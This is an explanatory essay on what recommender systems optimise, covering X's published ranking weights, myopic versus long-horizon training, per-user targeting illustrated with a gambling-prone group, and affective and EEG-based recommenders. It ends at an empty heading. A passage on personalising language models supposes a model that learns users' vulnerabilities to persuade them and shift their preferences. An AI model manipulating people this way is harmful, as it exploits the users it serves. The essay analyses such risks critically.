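# Optimising recommender systems on users' measured feedback: effects on welfare, preferences and manipulation

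## What a recommender system is trained to maximise

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for a user. Recommender systems produce the Facebook feed, the For You tab on X, YouTube's home page and the suggestions in an online shop. Each platform holds far more items than anyone could look at, so the order strongly affects which ones a user sees. The large platforms order items by predicting how the user will respond to them.

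A recommender system's policy is the rule that turns a user's record into the next items shown. Measured feedback is any response that the platform records, such as a click, the seconds spent on a video, a reply or a survey answer. Engagement is the part of this feedback that consists of behaviour on the platform. Most policies predict the individual user's feedback on each available item, combine the predictions for each item into a weighted sum, and put the items with the highest totals at the top.

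### From a pool of items to a feed

According to *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022), large platforms chain several filtering algorithms together, each passing a smaller set of posts to the next, because they cannot run their most computationally demanding model on every post each time somebody opens the app. X, formerly Twitter, is the best documented example because it publishes much of its ranking code.

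The first step is candidate selection. According to X (2026), some candidates on its platform are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across the whole platform. For this search, one neural network turns the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, a vector **u**, and a second network turns every post into a vector **v** of the same length. The system retrieves the posts with the largest dot product, **u**·**v** = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, which is large when a post resembles what the user has engaged with before. Filters then drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked authors and posts containing muted keywords. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, a few thousand candidates enter the process, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the user's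 screen. The extra 15 allow for posts that a later check removes for breaking visibility rules.

In the second step, prediction, X uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) that its engineers adapted from Grok-1, a model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI. For each candidate, the model outputs a separate probability for each of many actions. X lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author, and negative ones such as tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. By August the count had risen to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

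Strictly speaking, nobody trains this model to maximise engagement. Engineers train it to guess correctly. For every past showing of a post the platform has a record of whether the user replied (y = 1) or did not (y = 0), and the standard training procedure adjusts the model so as to shrink the penalty −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which grows as the predicted probability p strays from what happened. The maximising begins in the third step, when the system combines the predictions into one number and sorts by it:

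score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + w₃·E(watch time) + …

Here P is a predicted probability, E a predicted average amount, and each w a weight that the company chooses.

An example with invented predictions for one user and two posts shows how much depends on the weights. Post A, a photograph of a friend's garden, has P(like) = 0.20 and P(reply) = 0.01. Post B, a rude remark about cyclists, has P(like) = 0.05 and P(reply) = 0.06. The predicted viewing time is 20 seconds for each. The example uses X's August 2026 weights of 0.5 for a like and 0.004 for a second of viewing, and varies only the weight on replies.

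| Weight on replies | Score of post A | Score of post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.19 | 0.025 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.165 | A |
| 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.23 | 0.025 + 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.405 | B |

The order reverses once the weight on replies passes 1.5. Only the company's judgement of what a reply is worth has changed, while the user, the posts and the accuracy of the predictions are the same. People often reply to disagree.

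*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weight on reports in X's August settings (−234) multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. When the settings came out, many people divided this weight by the weight on likes (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to make any difference. If the predicted chance of a report is one in ten thousand, the post loses 0.0234 points, about what a 4.7% chance of a like would add.

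X then adjusts the total. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts that the user does not follow keep 75%. X may also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place, and a last step spreads out posts that are too similar. People still set the objective's weights and discounts by hand, although X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That claim may well be true of the model's inputs.

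### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an opinion that a user gives deliberately, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the platform infers an opinion, such as a click or the time spent on a video. The distinction is blurry. Twitter's older code repository, *the algorithm*, classes likes and replies as explicit signals, and profile visits and clicks as implicit ones. But a user who replies to a post is usually talking to its author, and may not intend to give the ranking system feedback.

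Platforms rely on implicit feedback mostly because there is so much of it. Every scroll produces some with no effort from the user, whereas few people answer surveys, and those who do may not resemble the rest. X shows a survey only occasionally, in the twelfth position of the feed, while its model predicts a viewing time for every candidate. But implicit feedback is ambiguous. Three minutes of viewing may mean that the user was absorbed, or that they put the phone down and walked away.

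Survey answers are scarce, so a platform can train a model on them to predict how other users would have answered. The predicted answer then becomes another term in the weighted sum. Even so, the survey does not quite measure users' happiness, since Krauth counts ratings, along with click rates, as indirect proxies for it.

### The next response or the next few months

Everything so far concerns a single decision. A myopic system picks the item x that maximises the expected feedback r on this one showing, given the user's history h:

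choose x to maximise E[r | h, x]

A long-horizon system looks for the policy π that maximises the sum of feedback over a long run of showings:

choose π to maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. The usual method for the second problem is reinforcement learning. A program tries sequences of actions, or uses logs of them, and improves its policy by favouring those that led to higher totals.

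A myopic system and a long-horizon system can choose different videos for the same user. Suppose one style of video holds a user for 10 minutes per visit and leaves a 50% chance of another visit, and a second style holds the user for 8 minutes and leaves a 70% chance. A myopic system picks the first. If the system shows the same style on every visit and γ is close to 1, the expected totals are 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes for the first and 8/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 27 minutes for the second, so a long-horizon system picks the second. The calculation is the same whether the user comes back because the videos were good or because a habit has formed.

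For what follows, the most important difference between myopic and long-horizon training is whether the system's choice of items takes into account how they will change the user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models the user's state, meaning their current tastes, beliefs, habits and mood, as depending on their previous state and the list of items the system has just shown. Recommendations therefore change users under either kind of training, but only long-horizon training counts the later feedback that results from these changes in the total it maximises, so only there do they affect which items the system chooses.

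Outsiders can't easily tell how far the industry has moved to long-horizon optimisation. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a growing trend and cite work from YouTube and Meta, with significant gains in live use. But a year later, the Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz wrote in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that most practical recommenders of any importance still optimise locally and myopically. X's published score looks myopic, since the fifteen actions X lists are all responses to the post on the screen. However, companies commonly choose their weights by experiment, giving different weights to different groups of users and comparing the groups over weeks, sometimes on how many people come back. The people choosing the weights can therefore select for long-term use even when the ranker itself is myopic.

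### How the targets have changed

Early research on recommender systems mostly aimed to predict star ratings. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could cut the error of its rating predictions by 10%, with error defined as the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual stars. Ratings were explicit but sparse, and advertising-funded platforms had far more clicks than ratings. Ranking by clicks rewards misleading titles and thumbnails, because users click before they see the content. YouTube switched to watch time in 2012 for this reason, and by its own later account, views immediately fell 20%.

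Facebook made the next well-known change in January 2018, when it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", in practice posts likely to start conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Twitter's ranking code, first published in March 2023, also gave replies more weight than likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an outside reading of that code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. In *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a former Facebook data scientist likens the emphasis on replies to Facebook's 2018 policy.

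That emphasis has since weakened at X, at least officially. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the feed had once favoured replies but said "this is no longer true". A reply still weighed ten times as much as a like in August 2026, but the weights alone can't show whether he is right, because replies are much rarer than likes and a large weight on a small probability may add little to the typical score. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes later changes that point towards time and completion, including better prediction of viewing time and a retrieval step that engineers trained to find posts that people read to the end.

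Meta and YouTube publicly describe their current aims in warmer terms than "engagement". Meta says Facebook gathers the posts a user could see, then uses thousands of signals, many of them past likes, shares and comments, to predict "what you will find most interesting". YouTube refers to viewers' satisfaction and says it combines clicks and watch time with survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. X's documentation more bluntly describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

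### The ranking code that X has published

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X replaced the 2023 code with a new, transformer-based release on 20 January 2026, and that Musk promised an update every four weeks. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release a "redacted" version of the algorithm and worried that it only seemed to be open to outside audit. A release in May added a small pre-trained version of the model, but X's description of the score still gave no figures for its weights.

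X published the weights in August, in a release ten to fifteen times larger. It still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The August figures below come from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* and the two outside readings of the code. The later figures come only from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which goes through each release with an AI model's help. X has not confirmed his account.

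| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, release after 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply, when user and author follow each other | 20 (otherwise 5) | 20 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block | about −31 | −31.2 |
| Mute | about −59 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight would not change the order of the feed. Mick presents the newest figure for "not interested" as a tougher penalty, which is true relative to reports or shares. But the ratio of the penalty to the weight on likes has fallen from 86 to 79 since August, because the weight on likes rose faster. Such figures go out of date quickly. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* made this point about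 the 2023 weights, which Twitter had already revised once by the time the analysis appeared.

The latest releases also contain a different kind of change, which removes a term from the sum for certain posts. X now labels posts that appear to fish for replies, and says that its system ignores predicted replies when ranking them. It has similar labels for posts that fish for shares and clicks. Mick found that X looks up the labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed, but the public code lacks the part of the ranker that would remove the term. He believes the rule is live but cannot confirm it.

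## The average feeling an item produces and the response of one user

Each prediction in a score like X's is about one viewer and one post. A recommender system could instead rank posts by how people feel about them on average and show everyone the same list. X's approach differs in measuring behaviour instead of feeling, and in predicting for individuals instead of taking an average. People easily confuse these two differences, and then blame personalisation for harm that comes from measuring behaviour, or the reverse.

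### The two targets

Item-level affect is the average feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, that an item produces across people. Let f(u, i, s) be how good or bad user u feels about item i when in state s, on a scale from −1 to 1. The item-level affect of item i is then

a(i) = the average of f(u, i, s) over all users u, each in their present state s

The average feeling an item produces is one number per item. The per-user response, r(u, i, s), is how user u, in their present state s, responds to item i, so it has a separate value for every user, item and moment. The response can be a feeling, in which case r is the same as f, or behaviour, such as minutes spent watching.

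The formula includes the state s because one person can respond to the same item differently on different days. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) distinguishes attitudes (fairly stable likes and dislikes) from emotions (short, intense reactions to something specific) and moods (longer and more diffuse). Someone who usually likes loud music may want something quiet after a stressful day.

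Outsiders can estimate something like a(i) from public data. In *Measuring the Diversity of Facebook Reactions to Research*, Freeman, Alhoori and Shahzad (2020) analysed 6.4 million reactions, such as "Love" and "Anger", to 33,662 research articles shared on Facebook. They measured how positive, how intense and how mixed the reactions to each article were. Readers can tell from a mixed score that people disagreed about an article, but not who felt what. The researchers deliberately avoided collecting data on individuals, which the platform itself has.

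### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A platform has 100 users, of whom 60 are general viewers, 30 are folk-music fans and 10 are prone to gambling. It has four videos and shows each user one of them. Each cell below gives the feeling a video produces, followed by the minutes a user watches.

| Video | General viewers (60) | Folk fans (30) | Gambling-prone (10) | Average of all 100 |
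|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.4; 4 min | 0.4; 4 min | 0.4; 4 min | 0.40; 4.0 min |
| Outrage clip | −0.2; 6 min | −0.2; 6 min | −0.2; 6 min | −0.20; 6.0 min |
| Gambling stream | −0.1; 1 min | −0.1; 1 min | −0.8; 20 min | −0.17; 2.9 min |
| Folk concert | 0; 1 min | 0.9; 8 min | 0; 1 min | 0.27; 3.1 min |

A system that maximises average feeling shows everyone the documentary. One that maximises each user's own feeling shows folk fans the concert and everyone else the documentary, so the mean feeling is (60 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4)/100 = 0.55. A system that maximises average minutes shows everyone the outrage clip. One that maximises each user's own minutes shows general viewers the outrage clip, folk fans the concert and gambling-prone users the gambling stream, so the mean feeling is (60 × −0.2 + 30 × 0.9 + 10 × −0.8)/100 = 0.07.

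| What the system maximises | General viewers feel | Folk fans feel | Gambling-prone users feel | Mean feeling | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average feeling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Each user's feeling | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 5.2 |
| Average minutes | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 6.0 |
| Each user's minutes | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.07 | 8.0 |

Targeting individuals instead of using averages raises the mean feeling from 0.40 to 0.55 when the system optimises for feeling, and from −0.20 to 0.07 when it optimises for minutes. Switching from feeling to minutes lowers the mean feeling by 0.60 if the system uses averages and by 0.48 if it targets individuals. Personalisation makes no difference for general viewers, so their whole loss comes from the switch to minutes.

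Personalisation does not harm gambling-prone users while the system maximises feeling. Switching the system to maximise minutes, without personalisation, lowers their feeling from 0.4 to −0.2. Making both changes lowers it to −0.8, because the system can then increase minutes by identifying these users and showing them the one video that keeps them watching for 20 minutes.

Whatever the numbers, if a system correctly predicts each user's response and chooses the best item for each, no user gives less of the target response than they would if everyone got the same item. Nobody therefore feels worse if the target is feeling, but if the target is minutes watched, this guarantees only that nobody watches for less time.

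### Tastes, weaknesses and misleading averages

The folk fans benefit from personalisation under both measures. A system that works with averages would never show them the concert, because it comes second on average feeling and third on average minutes. They feel 0.9 under either individual target, because the video that feels best to them is also the one they watch longest. Ranking by engagement serves people's tastes whenever this is true.

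The same mechanism also rewards a system for exploiting a user's weakness. A system that works with averages would never show the gambling stream either, because the stream has the lowest average minutes of the four videos. This protects gambling-prone users, but only because most people find the stream dull.

In practice, a system isn't certain which group a user belongs to. If it assigns probability p to a user being gambling-prone, the gambling stream's expected viewing time is 20p + 1(1 − p) minutes, which exceeds the outrage clip's 6 minutes when p is above 5/19, or about 26%. If p is instead the probability that a user is a folk fan, the concert's expected viewing time is 8p + 1(1 − p) minutes, and p has to be above 5/7, or about 71%. The system will show the gambling stream on much weaker evidence than the concert because one user who watches for 20 minutes makes up for several who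 leave after one minute.

An item's average score also stops being a useful guide to whom it harms. The gambling stream's average feeling (−0.17) is slightly less negative than the outrage clip's (−0.20), so a reviewer with only the averages would worry more about the clip. But the average covers all 100 users, and a system that maximises each user's minutes shows the stream only to the ten who feel −0.8. Averages for the whole platform don't reveal this harm either. When the company switches from maximising average minutes to maximising each user's minutes, viewing time rises from 6 to 8 minutes and mean feeling rises by 0.27, but a tenth of the users go from −0.2 to −0.8.

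A similar real case comes from Meta. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, its researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about whether Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then sampled what they saw over three months. Posts that the researchers classed as close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad saw, against 3.3% for the others. The average, weighted by group size, is about 4.7%, which matches neither group. The posts broke no rules, and Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule-breaking, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content.

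The researchers wrote that they could not establish whether such posts made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who already felt bad sought them out. The study therefore can't show how much of the bad feeling Instagram caused. Even if the teenagers did seek the posts out, the ranking could still be partly responsible, because a system that predicts each user's engagement shows more of a topic to anyone who lingers on it, whatever their reason.

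Finally, the system can alter the state s. Showing an item to one person once barely changes a(i), an average over everybody, but it may change how that person responds to the next item. In the example, a general viewer yields 6 minutes and a gambling-prone one yields 20, so a long-horizon system would gain by making a general viewer gambling-prone.

### How much people's responses differ

The example assumes groups that respond very differently to the same video. Researchers measure how much real people differ by splitting the variation in a set of ratings into parts. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, a paper on how people judge faces, lists three: the stimulus (some faces get higher ratings from everyone), the participant (some people give higher ratings to everything) and the interaction between them (this person likes this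 face more than the other two parts would predict).

Only the interaction between user and item gives a system grounds for showing different people different things. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) found that, in the ratings Netflix released for its prize, users' average ratings varied nearly as much (a variance of 0.231) as films' average ratings did (0.276). These differences between users' averages don't justify different recommendations, because a user who rates everything a star higher than other people still puts the films in the same order.

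The interaction between person and item often accounts for the largest share of the variance in responses. In *The magic, memory, and curiosity fMRI dataset of people viewing magic tricks*, people watched videos of magic tricks and rated how curious each one made them. Differences between tricks explained 6.7% of the variance in ratings, and differences between people explained 22.8%. The other 70% or so reflects how particular people responded to particular tricks, but it overstates personal taste because it also includes passing whims and careless answers.

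Researchers can separate lasting taste from noise in ratings by asking the same people twice. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* applied this method to ratings of how much listeners liked recorded voices. The correlation between a listener's first and second ratings averaged 0.49, so the ratings contained a lot of noise. Individual taste accounted for between 59% (for speech addressed to infants) and 75% (for speech addressed to adults) of the variation that was stable over time, and taste shared among listeners accounted for the rest. These percentages exclude differences in how generously each listener rated overall.

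An average can be very precise and still be a poor guide to any one person. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports ratings of the beauty of photographs from a standard set. When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, but one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. The averages agree so closely because individual tastes cancel out in a large group. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, a standard formula gives the correlation between the averages of two groups of sixty people as (60 × 0.40)/(1 + 59 × 0.40) = 0.976. Adding raters makes a(i) more precise, but even a perfect average would explain only about 40% of the variation in one person's ratings.

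Some items divide people much more than others. In *A robust multivariate structure of interindividual covariation*, participants viewed 144 short visual narratives and rated how pleasant they felt after each on a nine-point scale. The standard deviation between viewers ranged from 0.63 for the narrative they agreed on most to 1.88 for the one they agreed on least. If ratings of the most divisive narrative followed a bell curve, about a third of viewers would have been about 1.9 points or more from its average.

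There is also some evidence that people agree more on how an item feels than on what they would do about it. *iNews* (2025) collected readers' responses to news posts and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.468 for how pleasant or unpleasant a post felt, 0.145 for how stirring it was, 0.079 for how relevant it was to the reader and 0.057 for whether the reader intended to share it. If actual sharing follows the same pattern, personalisation would help a system that targets behaviour even more than one that targets feeling. This inference is weak because people may not share what they say they intend to, and because alpha can also be low when most readers give the same answer to nearly every post.

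Findings are mixed on whether knowing what sort of person a user is would be enough to predict their response. *Persona-E²* (2026), a dataset of 112,000 emotional responses to news, social media posts and accounts of people's lives, found that readers of the same personality type agreed with one another more than with readers in general, by up to 27% for one type. But the *StreetArt4Sustainability dataset* found that nationality, gender, age and two further traits together explained only 3.1% of the variance in how pleasant people found pictures of street art, and 11% of the variance in how interested they felt. A person's own history probably reveals more than any such trait, which helps to explain why platforms keep so much of it.

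### Differences in how social media affects people

Studies of particular items can't show how people feel after an evening of scrolling. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and other psychologists in the Netherlands asked teenagers about their social media use and mood six times a day for a week, then estimated a separate effect for each teenager. After looking at content without posting or chatting (passive use), 46% of the teenagers felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

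*Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), a longer and more recent study, reports more negative results. It collected 44,211 daily diaries from 479 teenagers over 100 days in 2023. On average, a teenager was slightly less happy on days of heavier use (a standardised effect of −0.08). The effect on happiness was negative for 64.3% of them, positive for 11.3%, and too small to count for 24.4%. TikTok had a negative effect on more than two-thirds of its users and a positive one on fewer than 5%, whereas Snapchat, used mainly for messaging friends, had a positive effect on the happiness of 41.4%. The researchers point out that many earlier studies predate the shift to platforms like TikTok. Their estimates link use and mood on the same day, so some of the effect may come from teenagers scrolling more on unhappy days.

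These differences between people don't seem to last. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, followed 297 teenagers for two three-week periods about six months apart and estimated each one's personal effect in both. The two estimates had a correlation of between 0.05 and 0.25, so teenagers whom social media made unhappier than most in the first period were only slightly more likely than others to respond that way in the second. The first Dutch Covid lockdown fell between the two periods, which may have changed people more than half a year usually does. The estimates were also noisy, since they relied on an average of 97 surveys per teenager in the first period and 73 in the second, and noise lowers a correlation. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to protect vulnerable users by identifying them only once. The responses seem to depend a good deal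 on the state s as well as on the user u.

### The case for individual targets, and its limits

The best measure of how personalisation affects engagement comes from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to two million users and about 7,000 titles. They estimate that ranking titles by popularity, the best method that ignores individual differences, would reduce engagement by 12%, and that returning to the personalised method Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%. Both changes would also narrow the range of titles people watch. These figures are model predictions, but the model's predictions of what viewers switch to agreed fairly well with a real experiment (a correlation of 0.86). *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a field experiment at Netflix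 in which better recommendations increased both viewing and users' reliance on them.

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why a user who gets a recommendation is more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the gap arises because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch, and 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 42% comes from picking the people whom the recommendation sways most, which would help the folk fans in the example but harm the gambling-prone users. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, decline to put a precise value on any of this for users.

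Researchers are having a similar argument about language models. Developers commonly train these models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, fitting a reward model that predicts those choices, and adjusting the language model to score well on it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that this produces one standard for everybody. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with all of them, and someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in a single size. She also argues that averaging treats disagreement as noise, so a reward model can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one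 that half of them love and half dislike.

She claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. That is right if the system targets what people actually prefer and predicts it correctly, as the second row of the example illustrates. However, she would have models keep learning from engagement as well as from ratings and corrections. To the extent that they learn from engagement, her proposal also targets behaviour instead of preferences, and her claim is no longer guaranteed to hold for what users care about.

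The claim also depends on the system knowing what each person prefers. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a system designed to give each user their favourite of two items, but which has only a noisy signal of whether they belong to the majority or the minority. When the signal is unclear, the system recommends the majority's favourite, because more users belong to that group. If the minority is 10% of users and the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation half the distance between the two groups' average signals, Haupt's formula for the cut-off between the two recommendations implies that 98% of the majority get their favourite item but only about 46% of the minority do.

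Haupt also claims that the minority's item never reaches more than the minority's share of users if the error is symmetric between the groups. That holds for bell-shaped noise but not in general. If a yes-or-no signal is right 95% of the time for both groups, the best policy is to follow it, and the minority's item goes to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14% of users, more than the minority's 10% share. The practical worry remains, since people with unusual tastes lose most when the signals are poor. Noise protects gambling-prone users much less, because the stream needs only a 26% chance of being right to be recommended.

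Gârbacea concedes that personalisation brings serious risks. A model that learns someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could use them to persuade that person, and it might slowly shift their preferences towards whatever is commercially or politically useful while appearing to serve them. It could also surround people with views they already hold and infer their health or politics from innocent-looking choices, and it might satisfy their present values so well that they never have reason to reconsider them. She replies that a single standard for everyone also influences people, by making them more alike, and that the risks of personalisation are "real but manageable". She gives some support for the first claim, citing research in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after prolonged use of language models, but much less evidence that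 the risks are manageable.

She would manage them by limiting what a model may adapt. Tone, length and level of difficulty may vary freely from person to person, while sensitive topics and vulnerable people need safeguards. Accuracy, and the rules on content that could harm users or others, must be the same for everyone. This division is sensible for a chatbot, where much of the variation is in style. It fits a recommender system less well, because a recommender adapts the choice of item, and an item can be harmless to most people and bad for a few. A uniform rule based on average harm would allow the gambling stream. Keeping it from the ten people it hurts would require identifying them, using the same intimate data that makes it possible to exploit them.

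## Measuring feelings from text, faces and brain signals

The worked example assumed that a platform knows how each video makes each user feel, but real platforms can't observe feelings directly. Researchers try to infer them from what people write, how their faces move and signals from sensors on the skin or scalp. If the inferences were good enough, a platform could optimise for a target that seems much closer to welfare than minutes watched.

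### How affective recommenders work

An affective recommender uses estimates of people's feelings to choose items. Many of these systems describe a feeling with two numbers, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Joy has high valence and high arousal, while sadness is low on both. Other systems sort feelings into categories such as joy, anger and fear.

Hasan and Bunescu, who reviewed 207 papers on the subject, describe a common design. The system estimates the user's current feeling and gives every item an emotional label based on material such as lyrics, reviews or film trailers. It then selects candidates as usual and reorders them by how well their labels suit the user. Systems use different signals to estimate feelings. One infers emotions from users' microblog posts to recommend music. Others read facial expressions from a camera, or the electrical conductance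 of the skin. Another music recommender uses only typing and mouse use, including how long the user holds down each key. Deezer's Flow Moods instead lets listeners pick one of six moods.

An item's label is usually the same for everyone, so it resembles the item-level affect a(i). The reading of the user estimates their state s. Neither gives f(u, i, s), the feeling that this song would produce in this listener now. A system could estimate that feeling by taking another reading after the song, and use the change as feedback for the next choice. It would also need a goal, such as matching the user's current feeling or countering it. Hasan and Bunescu mention action films for an excited viewer, which would match the feeling, and amusing content for a sad one, which would counter it.

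*Prediction of Music Pairwise Preferences from Facial Expressions* (Tkalčič, Maleki and colleagues, 2019) found that, in a laboratory, facial expressions predicted people's music preferences better than listening time did. A webcam filmed 75 people while they compared pairs of unfamiliar 15-second song clips. A model then used their expressions to predict whether they would say they preferred the first song, the second or neither. It was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a model based on listening time and 47.6% for always guessing the most common answer. The comparison somewhat favours facial expressions, because everyone had to hear at least ten seconds of each clip, so listening time could not vary much. The facial-expression model had also trained on other comparisons by the same people, so it might do worse with new people.

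Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Affective AI Safety* that the usual emotional categories are good enough for such uses. Psychologists dispute whether people everywhere express emotions in the same way, and a category like anger doesn't separate out frustration. Systems also misread the emotions of some demographic groups. People who know that a system is reading their feelings may start to control what they show, which would make the data unreliable even where the law allows companies to collect it.

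### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In the best-known experiment on how feeds affect feelings, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 without telling them. Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*.

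Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote.

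Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points (one word in a thousand), and more negative words, by 0.04 points. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative words, by 0.07 points, and more positive words, by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. If the figures followed a bell curve, a random user who saw fewer positive posts would have about a 50.6% chance of writing a smaller share of positive words than a random control user. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even effects this small would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

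The experiment varied people's feeds at random, so it is good evidence that the feed changed what they wrote, but much weaker evidence about what they felt. A word count scores "not happy" as positive, and people who see gloomy posts may write more gloomily without feeling any worse.

The study is now better known for the dispute over consent. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Critics objected that nobody had knowingly agreed to an experiment on their mood or had a chance to opt out, and Forbes reported that Facebook had added "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board did not review the design, because it judged that Cornell's researchers had only worked with results Facebook had already collected. The journal, PNAS, published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper. The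 journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. Defenders, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, replied that Facebook constantly alters its feed for business reasons, and that measuring the effects is better than remaining ignorant of them.

### EE-Motion and the EEG headband

*EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, 2027) describes a more recent system, a website that recommends songs using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The visitor first picks up to ten favourite tracks. The system represents each track as a vector, as X does with posts, and averages these vectors to represent the visitor's taste.

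The visitor then puts on a Muse 2, a consumer headband with four sensors that each take 256 readings a second. From the latest four seconds, the software estimates the strength of alpha waves (8–13 cycles per second) and beta waves (13–30), and averages twenty successive estimates to smooth them. Two formulas turn the strengths at the left and right of the forehead into stand-ins for valence and arousal:

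valence index = log(alpha right / alpha left)

arousal index = (beta left + beta right) / (alpha left + alpha right)

Suppose the alpha strength is 12 on the right and 10 on the left, and the beta strength is 6 on each side. The valence index is log(1.2) ≈ 0.18 and the arousal index is 12/22 ≈ 0.55. A fixed curve converts each index to a number between 0 and 1. The ranking model combines these two numbers with the visitor's taste and each track's valence and arousal labels, and returns ten tracks. The visitor can play and rate them, and ask for a new list as the readings change.

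The system uses feeling as an input to this ranking, but it is not trained to raise anyone's valence and never uses a song's effect on the readings as a reward.

The researchers tested the system's speed and ranking accuracy on a laptop. Each cycle finished within the 125 milliseconds between updates. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, based on how high the ten-track list ranked tracks that users had chosen. With one ranking model, the live version scored 0.0231 and the offline version 0.0236. With another, the live version scored 0.0164 and the offline version 0.0148. Neither difference was statistically significant. They report no experiment with listeners, so it is unknown whether the headband leads to better choices than the ten favourites alone.

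Roccotelli and colleagues call the two indices proxies "rather than validated emotion recognition". Visitors without a headband can drag a cursor to any combination of valence and arousal, and the ranking works the same way. This may be the more useful feature, since it lets people choose the mood they want.

### An emotion-aware feed with simulated users

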